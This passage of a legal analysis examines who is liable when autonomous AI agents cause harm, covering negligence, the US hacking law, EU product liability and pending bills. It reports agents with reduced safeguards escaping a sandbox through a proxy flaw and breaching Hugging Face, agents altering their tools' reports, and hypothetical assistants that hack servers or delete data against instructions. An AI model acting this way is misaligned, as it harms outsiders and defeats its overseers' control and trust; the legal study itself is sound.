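The third step is that the law already treats some non-human things as persons, so doing the same for agents would not be a radical change. Corporations are a real precedent, but they have shareholders who put in money and directors and employees who act for them, and an untraceable agent has neither. Someone who won a judgment against an agent that owns nothing could not collect any money. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold a deposit or carry insurance, but some person would have to pay for it, and a court could make that person liable directly.

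Weinstock speculates that a place in the legal system might lead untamed agents to "self-domesticate", as wolves are said to have done by staying near villages and behaving well enough to be fed. This assumes that agents would respond to legal incentives, which Desai and Riedl doubt. They also warn against treating the negative feedback that AI models receive in training as if it were human punishment.

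The strongest objection to legal personality for agents is that it could shield the companies behind them. A corporation's owners have some protection from its debts, so a developer could benefit if the law treated its agent as a separate person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning against letting those who profited from creating AI avoid liability for the consequences. Limiting personality to untraceable agents would reduce this danger but would also reward developers for making their agents hard to trace. For now the case for personality is weak, because the agent could not pay damages and a company that could pay might escape liability.

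### Contracts that make the customer responsible

The Singapore working group used an invented case to test a contract term of the "solely responsible" kind that Dickinson Wright describes. Alice uses a personal-assistant agent from company Y, under whose terms users remain responsible for the agent's actions. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The document holding her card details is offline for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the cloud provider's servers to get it and accidentally makes other people's documents public. Some of those people become victims of identity theft.

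Like the PocketOS traveller, the people whose documents leaked never accepted the terms, so the terms do not bind them. Lawyers call this rule privity. The clause may prevent Alice from recovering from Y, but it cannot stop the victims from suing Y, and it does not make the hack Alice's act for the purposes of their claims.

A clause can still affect who finally pays. Suppose Y's terms also require Alice to reimburse it for any damages, and the victims win $50,000 from Y. Y could then demand that sum from Alice. If she has only $5,000, Y bears the other $45,000. The victims get their $50,000 either way, as long as Y can pay.

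The working group thought that a disclaimer might also have an indirect effect, by influencing whether a firm owes a duty of care or how far that duty extends. It worried that every firm in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the whole risk fell on the end user. Some countries limit such terms, as Singapore does through its Unfair Contract Terms Act and its consumer protection law.

### When one agent hires another

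Now suppose that Nadia, who owns a bakery, asks her agent to repair her website. Her agent finds and hires a repair agent that a firm called Brightfix offers for $40 a job. Brightfix's agent fixes the site but also wipes the records of a florist whose website is on the same server. The florist has no contract with Nadia, Brightfix or the firm that runs Nadia's agent.

If the agents are tools, Brightfix is liable for the deletion because its tool did the damage. The animal analogy gives the same result, since Brightfix is in the position of the animal's keeper. The employment analogy also suggests that Brightfix is liable, but for a different reason. Nadia's agent hired Brightfix much as a homeowner hires a plumber, and people who hire independent contractors are usually not liable for the contractors' wrongs, because the contractor controls how the work is done.

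Agency law mainly determines who owes the $40. Nadia asked for a repair and set no limit on how to get it, so a human assistant could probably have reasonably thought she wanted help hired at a modest price. If so, she would owe Brightfix the fee, but hiring Brightfix would not by itself make the deletion her act. If her agent never revealed that it was acting for someone, the ordinary rule would make the agent itself a party to the contract. That is useless to Brightfix when the agent is software, so Brightfix would have to find Nadia.

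The answer changes if Nadia's agent told Brightfix's agent to erase everything on the server. Part of the harmful conduct would then trace back to her side, and the florist might have a claim against Nadia or the firm that runs her agent. In California, Brightfix could not use its agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could cite the instruction as evidence of someone else's fault. If Brightfix's agent had passed the job down a chain of other agents, the same rules would apply at each step, but the florist would need to know which person or company was behind each one.

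### What a court would need to see

Technical attribution means tracing which agent acted and for whom. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that current protocols for agents, such as the Model Context Protocol, can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. If the florist's server recorded that an agent with a valid credential had deleted her files, she could not trace the deletion to Brightfix from that record alone.

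One remedy is an identifier attached to the agent. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, identity, permissions, capabilities and authority. Participants at a workshop of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center discussed whether agents should have "license plates", and how anonymous these should be. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, although its authors are promoting their own design.

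Tags would work best where the other party can require them. A shop's software can refuse an order from an agent that does not identify its principal, and Desai and Riedl think such checks could be more reliable than trusting a human agent to be honest. Tags would help much less against an agent that breaks into a system, because a system that fails to keep an intruder out is unlikely to make it show its tag.

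A court would also need logs of the instructions the agent received, its permissions at the time, each action it took and each task it handed to another agent. An agent's written reasoning is useful but less reliable. In Alice's case, it showed that the agent knew it should consult her and went ahead because she was asleep. But the working group cautioned that such reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model decided. Logs are safest where the agent cannot alter them, since investigators of the Hugging Face breach found agents changing what their tools reported.

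The company being sued often holds the logs, and may not want to release them because of cost or secrecy. Singapore's working group suggested record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions to make it easier for victims to prove their case. Courts can already make a limited presumption of this kind. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada produced no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the customer's figure of C$380 per flight. A court could draw the same inference against Brightfix if its logs were missing, but only after the florist had found out that the agent was Brightfix's.

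## Fault: negligence and criminal intent when no one gave the order

Even when a victim knows whose agent did the damage, most claims require proof that somebody was at fault. Civil courts usually ask whether a person or company was careless, and criminal courts ask what a person knew or intended. Both questions are hard to answer when nobody ordered the act, because the people who run the agent may learn of it only afterwards, as OpenAI's staff did with the breach of Hugging Face.

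### Whether a developer owes strangers a duty

To prove negligence, a claimant must establish four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable precautions, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is a loss the law recognises. The Hugging Face security breach is the best-documented case for testing these elements, though any lawsuit is hypothetical. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plan to sue, according to TechSpot.

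People can sue for negligence only if the defendant owed them a duty of care. A driver must take care not to hit pedestrians, but a passer-by who sees a stranger's car rolling downhill usually has no duty to stop it. The developer of a general-purpose model can argue that it does not owe a duty to everyone a customer's agent might harm, because it cannot foresee what all its customers will do. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a panel of English legal experts thought such a developer unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

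That argument would help Anthropic in the PocketOS case more than it would help OpenAI here. OpenAI chose the task, reduced the safeguards and ran the agents itself, so it was the operator as well as the developer. The task was to exploit software vulnerabilities, and the people most obviously at risk from agents that escaped were the owners of other computers on the internet. OpenAI could reply that this group includes almost everyone, and A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people. But drivers owe a duty to anyone who happens to be on the road, so the size of the group is unlikely to defeat the claim by itself, and the kind of loss matters more.

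### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done in the defendant's position. The American judge Learned Hand made the best-known attempt to state this precisely in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sunk. Hand reasoned that whether its owner should have kept someone aboard depended on the burden of doing so (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P) and the severity of the resulting injury (L). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

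Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of harm. Suppose a developer is planning a week-long hacking test, and an escape would cost outsiders $5 million. Round-the-clock monitoring would cost $200,000. In early 2026 the developer reasonably believes monitoring would lower the chance of an escape from 3% to 1%. After reading about the July breaches, it believes monitoring would lower it from 12% to 4%. The developer could also spend $10,000 to cut a single link from the test machines to outside software, which would lower the chance by one percentage point.

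| Precaution | Cost | Fall in chance of escape | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, early 2026 | $200,000 | 2 points | $100,000 | No |
| Monitoring, after July 2026 | $200,000 | 8 points | $400,000 | Yes |
| Cutting the link, early 2026 | $10,000 | 1 point | $50,000 | Yes |

Monitoring cost the same on both dates, but what a reasonable developer knew about the danger had changed. The example also shows that a developer could be careless in omitting a cheap precaution yet have a good excuse for omitting an expensive one.

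The hardest term to estimate is P, the probability of an escape. In this example, monitoring is worth its cost if it lowers P by more than four percentage points, so two experts who estimate reductions of three and five points would reach opposite conclusions. Nobody has enough records of escapes to settle such a disagreement. In practice, courts seldom do this calculation and instead look at what others in the industry do. According to a 2024 report on tort liability quoted by Barnold Law (2024), tort law gives "significant credit to industry custom", so a developer without industry-leading safety practices may greatly increase its exposure to liability. A young industry may have few customs, though, and those it has may be too lax.

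Hugging Face would not need to rely much on custom, because OpenAI's own conduct is evidence of what it could have done. OpenAI would have to explain why the monitoring it considered worthwhile for most of its coding agents was not worthwhile for agents with reduced safeguards and instructions to hack. OpenAI might answer that it had isolated the tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr, that OpenAI had left only one link to the outside world, a third-party software proxy, and that the models found a vulnerability in it. Whether relying on that link was reasonable would depend partly on what OpenAI knew about the proxy's weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the containment they relied on and who approved it, since a documented risk analysis can be an effective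 defence against a charge of recklessness. It would also help against a claim of negligence, unless the record showed that someone had identified the danger and ignored it.

### What anyone could have foreseen

Before July 2026 no company had publicly admitted that its agents had broken out of a test and into another firm's servers. OpenAI and Delangue both called the incident "unprecedented", and Delangue also called it the first autonomous agent cyberattack. His description supports his request for an unusual response, but it would hurt Hugging Face in court, because an unprecedented event is harder to foresee. Some security researchers blame an error in isolating the test environment. Hugging Face would have a stronger case if it adopted their account, since poor isolation is a long-known mistake.

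OpenAI also had private warnings, including the unexpected internet access in late May and the server failure in early July. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that in July the company paused another of its most capable systems after the system repeatedly found ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If that happened before 11 July, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach; otherwise it would matter only to later incidents.

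After these disclosures, developers will find it harder to plead ignorance. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic discovered that its models had breached three organisations only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its test records, and two of those organisations had not noticed. Anthropic could argue that it had no public precedent to learn from because its tests dated back to April, but a developer that ran the same test in November with the same misconfigured internet connection could not.

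### Causation and the losses that count

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's negligence. OpenAI has given Hugging Face much of its evidence by concluding that its current monitoring would have raised an alert before the breach. OpenAI could argue that its staff might not have acted on an alert because they missed its significance, as they had with other signs, but that would be an uncomfortable defence because it relies on its employees being careless anyway.

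OpenAI might also argue that the agents' own choices broke the chain of causation, as a criminal's independent decision can. California's AB 316 limits that defence, so the dispute there would return to whether the warnings of May and July made the agents' conduct foreseeable.

Loss is the hardest element. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's costs were for investigation and repairs, so it could face the same obstacle as the stranded PocketOS traveller, whose loss was purely financial. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the expert panel's draft said that negligence liability for purely financial loss does not arise in England without a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily assumed a responsibility to the other. That relationship usually involves a contract, and an intruder does not ordinarily have one with its target.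 Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its servers, which are property, and that the repair costs followed from that damage. The argument is weaker for copied data, because the originals were still intact.

This rule affects prevention as well as compensation. In the monitoring example, suppose courts would recognise only $1 million of the outsiders' $5 million loss. After July 2026, monitoring would still avoid $400,000 of expected harm at a cost of $200,000, so the Hand formula would require it. But it would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $80,000, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it and risk the lawsuit.

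### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The English views above come from *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, and the taskforce published it on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation. It covers harm that nobody set out to cause, but leaves out data protection, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities, among other subjects. The statement does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026), and courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

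The taskforce is confident that the ordinary law of negligence applies to AI. Careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so are developers of narrow applications, such as a tool that reads medical scans. When AI acts autonomously, the taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

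Because the wording is "acts of the kind," it would probably be enough for Hugging Face that OpenAI could have foreseen that agents trained to hack might hack an outsider, even if it did not foresee this target or route. But a court could define the kind more narrowly, for example as agents cooperating to escape through a proxy, and then the harm would look much less foreseeable.

The taskforce treats misuse by criminals differently, comparing the developer to a knife maker, who knows that some buyers will stab people but is not usually liable for the injuries. The developer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could cause far more widespread harm than misuse of a knife. On the taskforce's reasoning, a victim may have a better claim against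 the developer if the agent attacked unprompted than if a criminal directed it.

The taskforce also concluded in the statement that nobody can be liable for an AI system's acts in the way an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, because only a person can commit such a wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee's careless use of an AI system. Some organisations also owe a non-delegable duty, which means they remain responsible for work they hand to somebody else. A hospital trust could therefore be liable for a faulty AI diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, and would have to recover the money from the tool's maker.

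On causation, the taskforce expects the but-for test to work in most cases but accepts that missing evidence could make it impossible to say what would otherwise have happened. Courts can help the victim by drawing inferences against a company that failed to keep records, or by hearing experts who rerun the system with different safeguards. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where science could not identify which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, the court accepted proof that a breach had materially increased the risk. Courts have not used that rule outside personal injury, so a company suing over a ruined database could not rely on it.

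The final version of the statement adds another route, which Mishcon de Reya calls material contribution to damage. It applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to one harm, but no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Suppose an agent erases a database because its operator gave it an excessive credential, the hosting company skipped a confirmation step and the developer ignored reports of similar errors. If none of these failures was necessary or sufficient to cause the loss, the strict test might let all three parties escape liability, but the victim could succeed against each under this approach. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this route should not apply to AI.

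A victim's own carelessness reduces the award but does not eliminate it. If a court valued a lost database at $50,000 and found its owner 30% responsible for leaving a powerful credential where the agent could access it, the owner would recover $35,000.

The taskforce is less certain about highly autonomous agents, acknowledging that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for them unless tort law develops further. This is in tension with its statement that such liability is "highly likely" where the acts were foreseeable. Both could be true if more autonomy makes it easier to predict that an agent will do something harmful but harder to predict what. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, who advised on the statement, also lists highly autonomous systems among the areas of real uncertainty.

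The taskforce suggested that an application developer that has already issued updates to address risks may be more likely to owe a duty of care, so fixing problems could perversely increase its exposure to liability. A&O Shearman thinks this effect is weaker than it looks, because a developer that withholds updates makes harm more likely and may be in breach if a court still finds that it owed a duty.

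### What the US hacking law requires people to intend

Criminal charges over the July breaches would most likely involve the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. It covers "protected" computers, which include practically every computer connected to the internet. Its offences combine different requirements for the defendant's state of mind.

It is an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. It is also an offence to knowingly transmit code and intentionally cause damage. The section that prosecutors would find most useful against an AI company covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness means disregarding a known risk. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by running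 a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a path, however narrow, to the internet.

Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access itself must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack practice targets and learned only afterwards that they had reached Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents, but neither covers this situation, because in both a person or company had chosen to reach the computers that were damaged. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But he had designed it to enter other people's computers, and misjudged only how much trouble it would cause. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), car owners adequately alleged intent because Porsche had sent their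 vehicles the software update that did the damage.

A prosecutor would have a stronger case if staff had known that agents were entering outsiders' systems and let them continue. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally, but it does not change what the government must prove.

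The CFAA also lets victims sue for damage or loss. This could solve Hugging Face's problem with financial losses, because loss under the statute includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and restoring systems. But a civil claim still requires a violation of the CFAA, so Hugging Face would face the same difficulty over intentional access.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the browsing. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March a trial court had barred Perplexity from doing this while the case continued.

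Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the same appeals court decided in that case that a website can revoke another company's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords with it. On 4 August, however, the judges vacated the order against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they read "whoever" in the statute as referring to a person, not a software tool, and concluded that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon.

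The judges relied on how the assistant worked. It took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers returned instructions on where to go next. Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon's servers, whereas Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges also noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

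The decision concerns agents that act for users and largely follow their directions. It was a preliminary ruling on whether Amazon was likely to succeed, and the judges left open claims in contract and tort. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose developer's servers contact the website directly.

Hugging Face's case differs from Amazon's in both respects. No customer had sent OpenAI's agents anywhere, and they ran under OpenAI's control before they spread to other machines. If courts must find a person behind the access, OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it intended the access. In the Singapore working group's example, a consumer named Alice asked her AI assistant to book a class, and it broke into a cloud provider on its own initiative. If a court treated Alice as the person who accessed the provider's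 servers, she would have a good defence, because she never intended it. If the court also accepted that the assistant's developer had not accessed them, nobody would have committed the offence.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would fill part of this gap by changing what prosecutors have to prove. MeriTalk describes separate rules for operators and developers. The CFAA would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue for orders to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

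The knowledge required of operators would concern running the agent, so a prosecutor might not have to show that anyone intended it to enter a particular computer. If the description means that the agent itself must act "recklessly", a court would have to decide what recklessness means for software, which has no state of mind that the law recognises. Judges would probably ask instead whether the operator was reckless.

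The rule for developers is close to negligence, since it depends on "reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards". OpenAI would struggle to deny knowledge after a test designed to measure hacking ability, so a case about the Hugging Face breach would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The Hand formula and the evidence about monitoring would be as relevant there as in a civil case, but prison would be a possible consequence. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies "to develop responsibly or face prison time". Critics can reasonably object to imprisoning people for what they should have known. According to Keith, speakers on the congressional panel about rogue agents also warned against automatically attributing criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. The objection has less force against the bill's civil provisions, because carelessness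 is an ordinary ground for damages.

The bill covers only hacking, so it would probably not help a business whose agent used a valid credential to delete its records, or the Philadelphia police who received a false tip. The senators had introduced the bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), so in early October it was at the beginning of the legislative process. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for additional AI regulation, which makes him less likely to sign it.

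### Whether existing fault law is enough

People who think existing law is adequate expect courts to examine human decisions about testing, supervision and access, as they have with many new technologies. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the taskforce's reasoning alongside the OpenAI breach and predicts that courts will reject the argument that "the AI did it". The standard of care also rises without new legislation because each published incident changes what a reasonable developer should know, as the monitoring example illustrates.

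The 2026 cases give this view some support. Most of the missing precautions were familiar, such as isolating a test network, monitoring it and limiting credentials. A court could find that omitting them was careless without a new theory of machine behaviour.

The opposing argument is that negligence covers only precautions that are already well established and that the victim can prove would have worked. An essay in Noema describes a developer that runs all the standard evaluations before releasing a model, which someone then manipulates into operating a huge internet scam. The developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, adds that judges decide how much care is enough but are likely to know less about the technology than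 the companies they judge.

Even when a developer has been careless, proving it can be difficult. Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence because OpenAI published a detailed account of its own failures. A small business whose supplier published nothing would have to obtain logs and hire experts, which might cost more than it lost. If experts cost $80,000 and the database cost $50,000 to rebuild, the business would lose money by suing unless it could recover its legal costs. The inferences and presumptions that the taskforce describes would help only businesses that could afford to sue.

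These arguments conflict less than they appear to. Negligence law works reasonably well when a developer has skipped a known precaution, someone has the evidence, and the loss is one that courts recognise, but it works badly when any of those conditions is missing. The CFAA has a narrower gap, because it requires intentional access and the people who ran the 2026 tests did not intend their agents to enter other companies' computers. Congress could close that gap with a bill like Hawley and Murphy's, but such a bill would not help the victim of a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. If that developer's agent broke into a bank, the bank would have no negligence claim and would bear the loss itself.

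## Liability without fault: defective products and dangerous activities

Two older kinds of strict liability would spare that bank from proving carelessness. One covers defective products. If a bottle of lemonade explodes in a customer's hand, the customer must prove that the bottle was faulty, but not that the bottler was careless. The other covers abnormally dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock to dig a tunnel must pay for its neighbours' cracked walls even if it did everything properly and the explosives were not defective. The bank would have to prove that the agent was defective under the first rule, but only that a dangerous activity had caused its loss under the second.

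### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* predicts that it will make claims over defective commercial AI software easier. The directive counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text) give AI systems as an example. It treats the software's developer as the manufacturer. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model is therefore the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer can also be liable if the defect is in the model.

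A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use it, its cybersecurity, and its ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer sued for negligence can argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, but that argument is much weaker in a product defect case, where the court decides whether the agent was safe enough.

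Two defences still matter for agents. The first protects a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence for some products. After the breaches of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that nobody knew agents might break out of a test. The second defence protects a company that never placed the product on the market or put it into service. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI said that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI would have a strong argument that the directive didn't apply to most of the breach.

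The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose Clara, who lives in Lyon, asks a commercial AI agent to sort her family photographs, and it deletes them. She pays a data-recovery firm €900 to get them back. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the agent's maker to disclose the agent's logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if Clara shows an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

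American courts can sometimes reach a similar result without a statute. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light, without examining its data. The closest equivalent for an agent is an obvious error, such as deleting the photographs it was told to sort. Neither approach helps someone who can't tell which company's agent did the damage.

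### The losses the directive leaves out

Clara has a good claim because she is a private person who lost private data. The directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. The 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500, but the new one has no minimum, so Clara could have claimed for a €90 repair. But if she could have restored the photographs from a free backup, she would probably have no financial loss to claim.

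The biggest gap is purely financial loss, which can't support a claim under the directive by itself and can defeat negligence claims too. A breach of privacy can't support a claim under the directive by itself either. Here is how some of the earlier cases would fare if they had happened in the EU under the new rules.

| Case | What the victim lost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Clara's photographs | Private data | Yes |
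| The unwanted eggs | $31.43 | No, the loss is purely financial |
| PocketOS | Business records | No, PocketOS is a company and used the data for work |
| The traveller with no rental car | A day's business | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Hugging Face | Copied data and repair costs | No, Hugging Face is a company |
| People whose documents Alice's agent exposed | Privacy, and money to identity thieves | No, unless they also suffered a recognised injury |

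The directive would do more for someone physically injured by an agent, but none of the incidents disclosed in 2026 involved physical injury. Victims in the table may have other claims. For example, EU data protection law gives a right to compensation, and companies can sue for negligence under national law.

Companies would have benefited most from a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission published in September 2022. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault claims easier to prove. A victim who had shown harm and fault could have relied on a presumption that the fault caused the harm (Herbosch 2025, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A German company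 whose database an agent destroyed must therefore prove causation under German law, with the help of any German rules that make this easier.

Even the Product Liability Directive depends on national law, because member states have to pass their own legislation to put it into effect. They had until 9 December 2026 to do so. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Clara's rights could therefore depend for a while on whether the French parliament had passed its legislation.

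### American tests for a defective design

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Judges often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body, publishes to guide them. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the intended design, such as a loose blade on one lawnmower in a thousand. A design defect affects every copy, and courts use two main tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the 1998 Third Restatement adopted the risk-utility test for design defects, which is closer to negligence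 than to strict liability.

The tests could produce different results in the PocketOS case. Few users would expect a coding agent to erase a company's database and backups during a routine task, so a claim under the consumer expectations test would be fairly easy to make. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant could propose that the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything, and the court would consider whether the added safety justified the delay. That claim is plausible because the precaution is simple. It would be much harder to sue over a model that deceived its users if no developer knew how to train one that never did. There might be no reasonable alternative design, so the victim could lose even though the product was dangerous.

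Courts must also decide whether an AI system is a product. *Garcia v. Character.AI* concerned a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The court let a product liability claim proceed and ruled that the app could be a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. In a newer case, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she is suing only the tool's creator, not the users, and that she alleges design and manufacturing defects and a failure to warn. Both cases concern chatbots, but if courts accept that a chatbot is a product, it will be hard to argue that an agent built on the same model is not.

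### The CLAIM Act and other bills

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The bank could therefore recover from a developer that had taken every precaution, whereas it would probably lose under Hawley and Murphy's bill, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not have violated it. Lawmakers circulate discussion drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill, so the CLAIM Act is at an even earlier stage than Hawley and Murphy's bill.

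Other bills are based more closely on product law, such as the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A claimant alleging defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, though circumstantial evidence could support an inference that a defect existed. The bill includes strict liability for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition but, as Drug & Device Law (2025) points out, no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Its text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, goes further than the EU directive by referring to harm to a "business or consumer", so a company like PocketOS might be able to use it.

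Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would go further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers could face strict liability for financial loss as well as injury and property damage. Claimants would not have to prove that an alternative design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". This could help claimants where nobody knows how to build a safer model, but courts would have to decide what the phrase means for a technology that is dangerous in some uses and valuable in others.

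None of these proposals had become law by October 2026. States have not adopted strict liability for AI developers either. California's AB 316 only removes one defense, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out. California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, a fault-based standard. A 2025 Rhode Island bill that would have made developers of advanced models strictly liable for some injuries to non-users did not pass.

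Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent of the Trump administration told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that would be strict liability. But Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Those laws mostly require proof of fault or a defect.

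### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the best-known argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he thinks liability may be the best tool for shaping AI developers' decisions. His argument depends on several premises, any of which could be wrong.

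He begins with the premise that developers of advanced AI do not bear the full cost of the risks they impose on people who have no say in the matter. The 2026 breaches support this. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's tests but had to rebuild its servers because of them.

His second premise is that negligence law does not correct the problem, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that still occurs. In theory, a court could find that releasing a model was itself careless, however many precautions the developer took. But judges mostly consider particular precautions, such as whether the developer should have monitored a test, and they are poorly placed to decide whether a whole product should exist.

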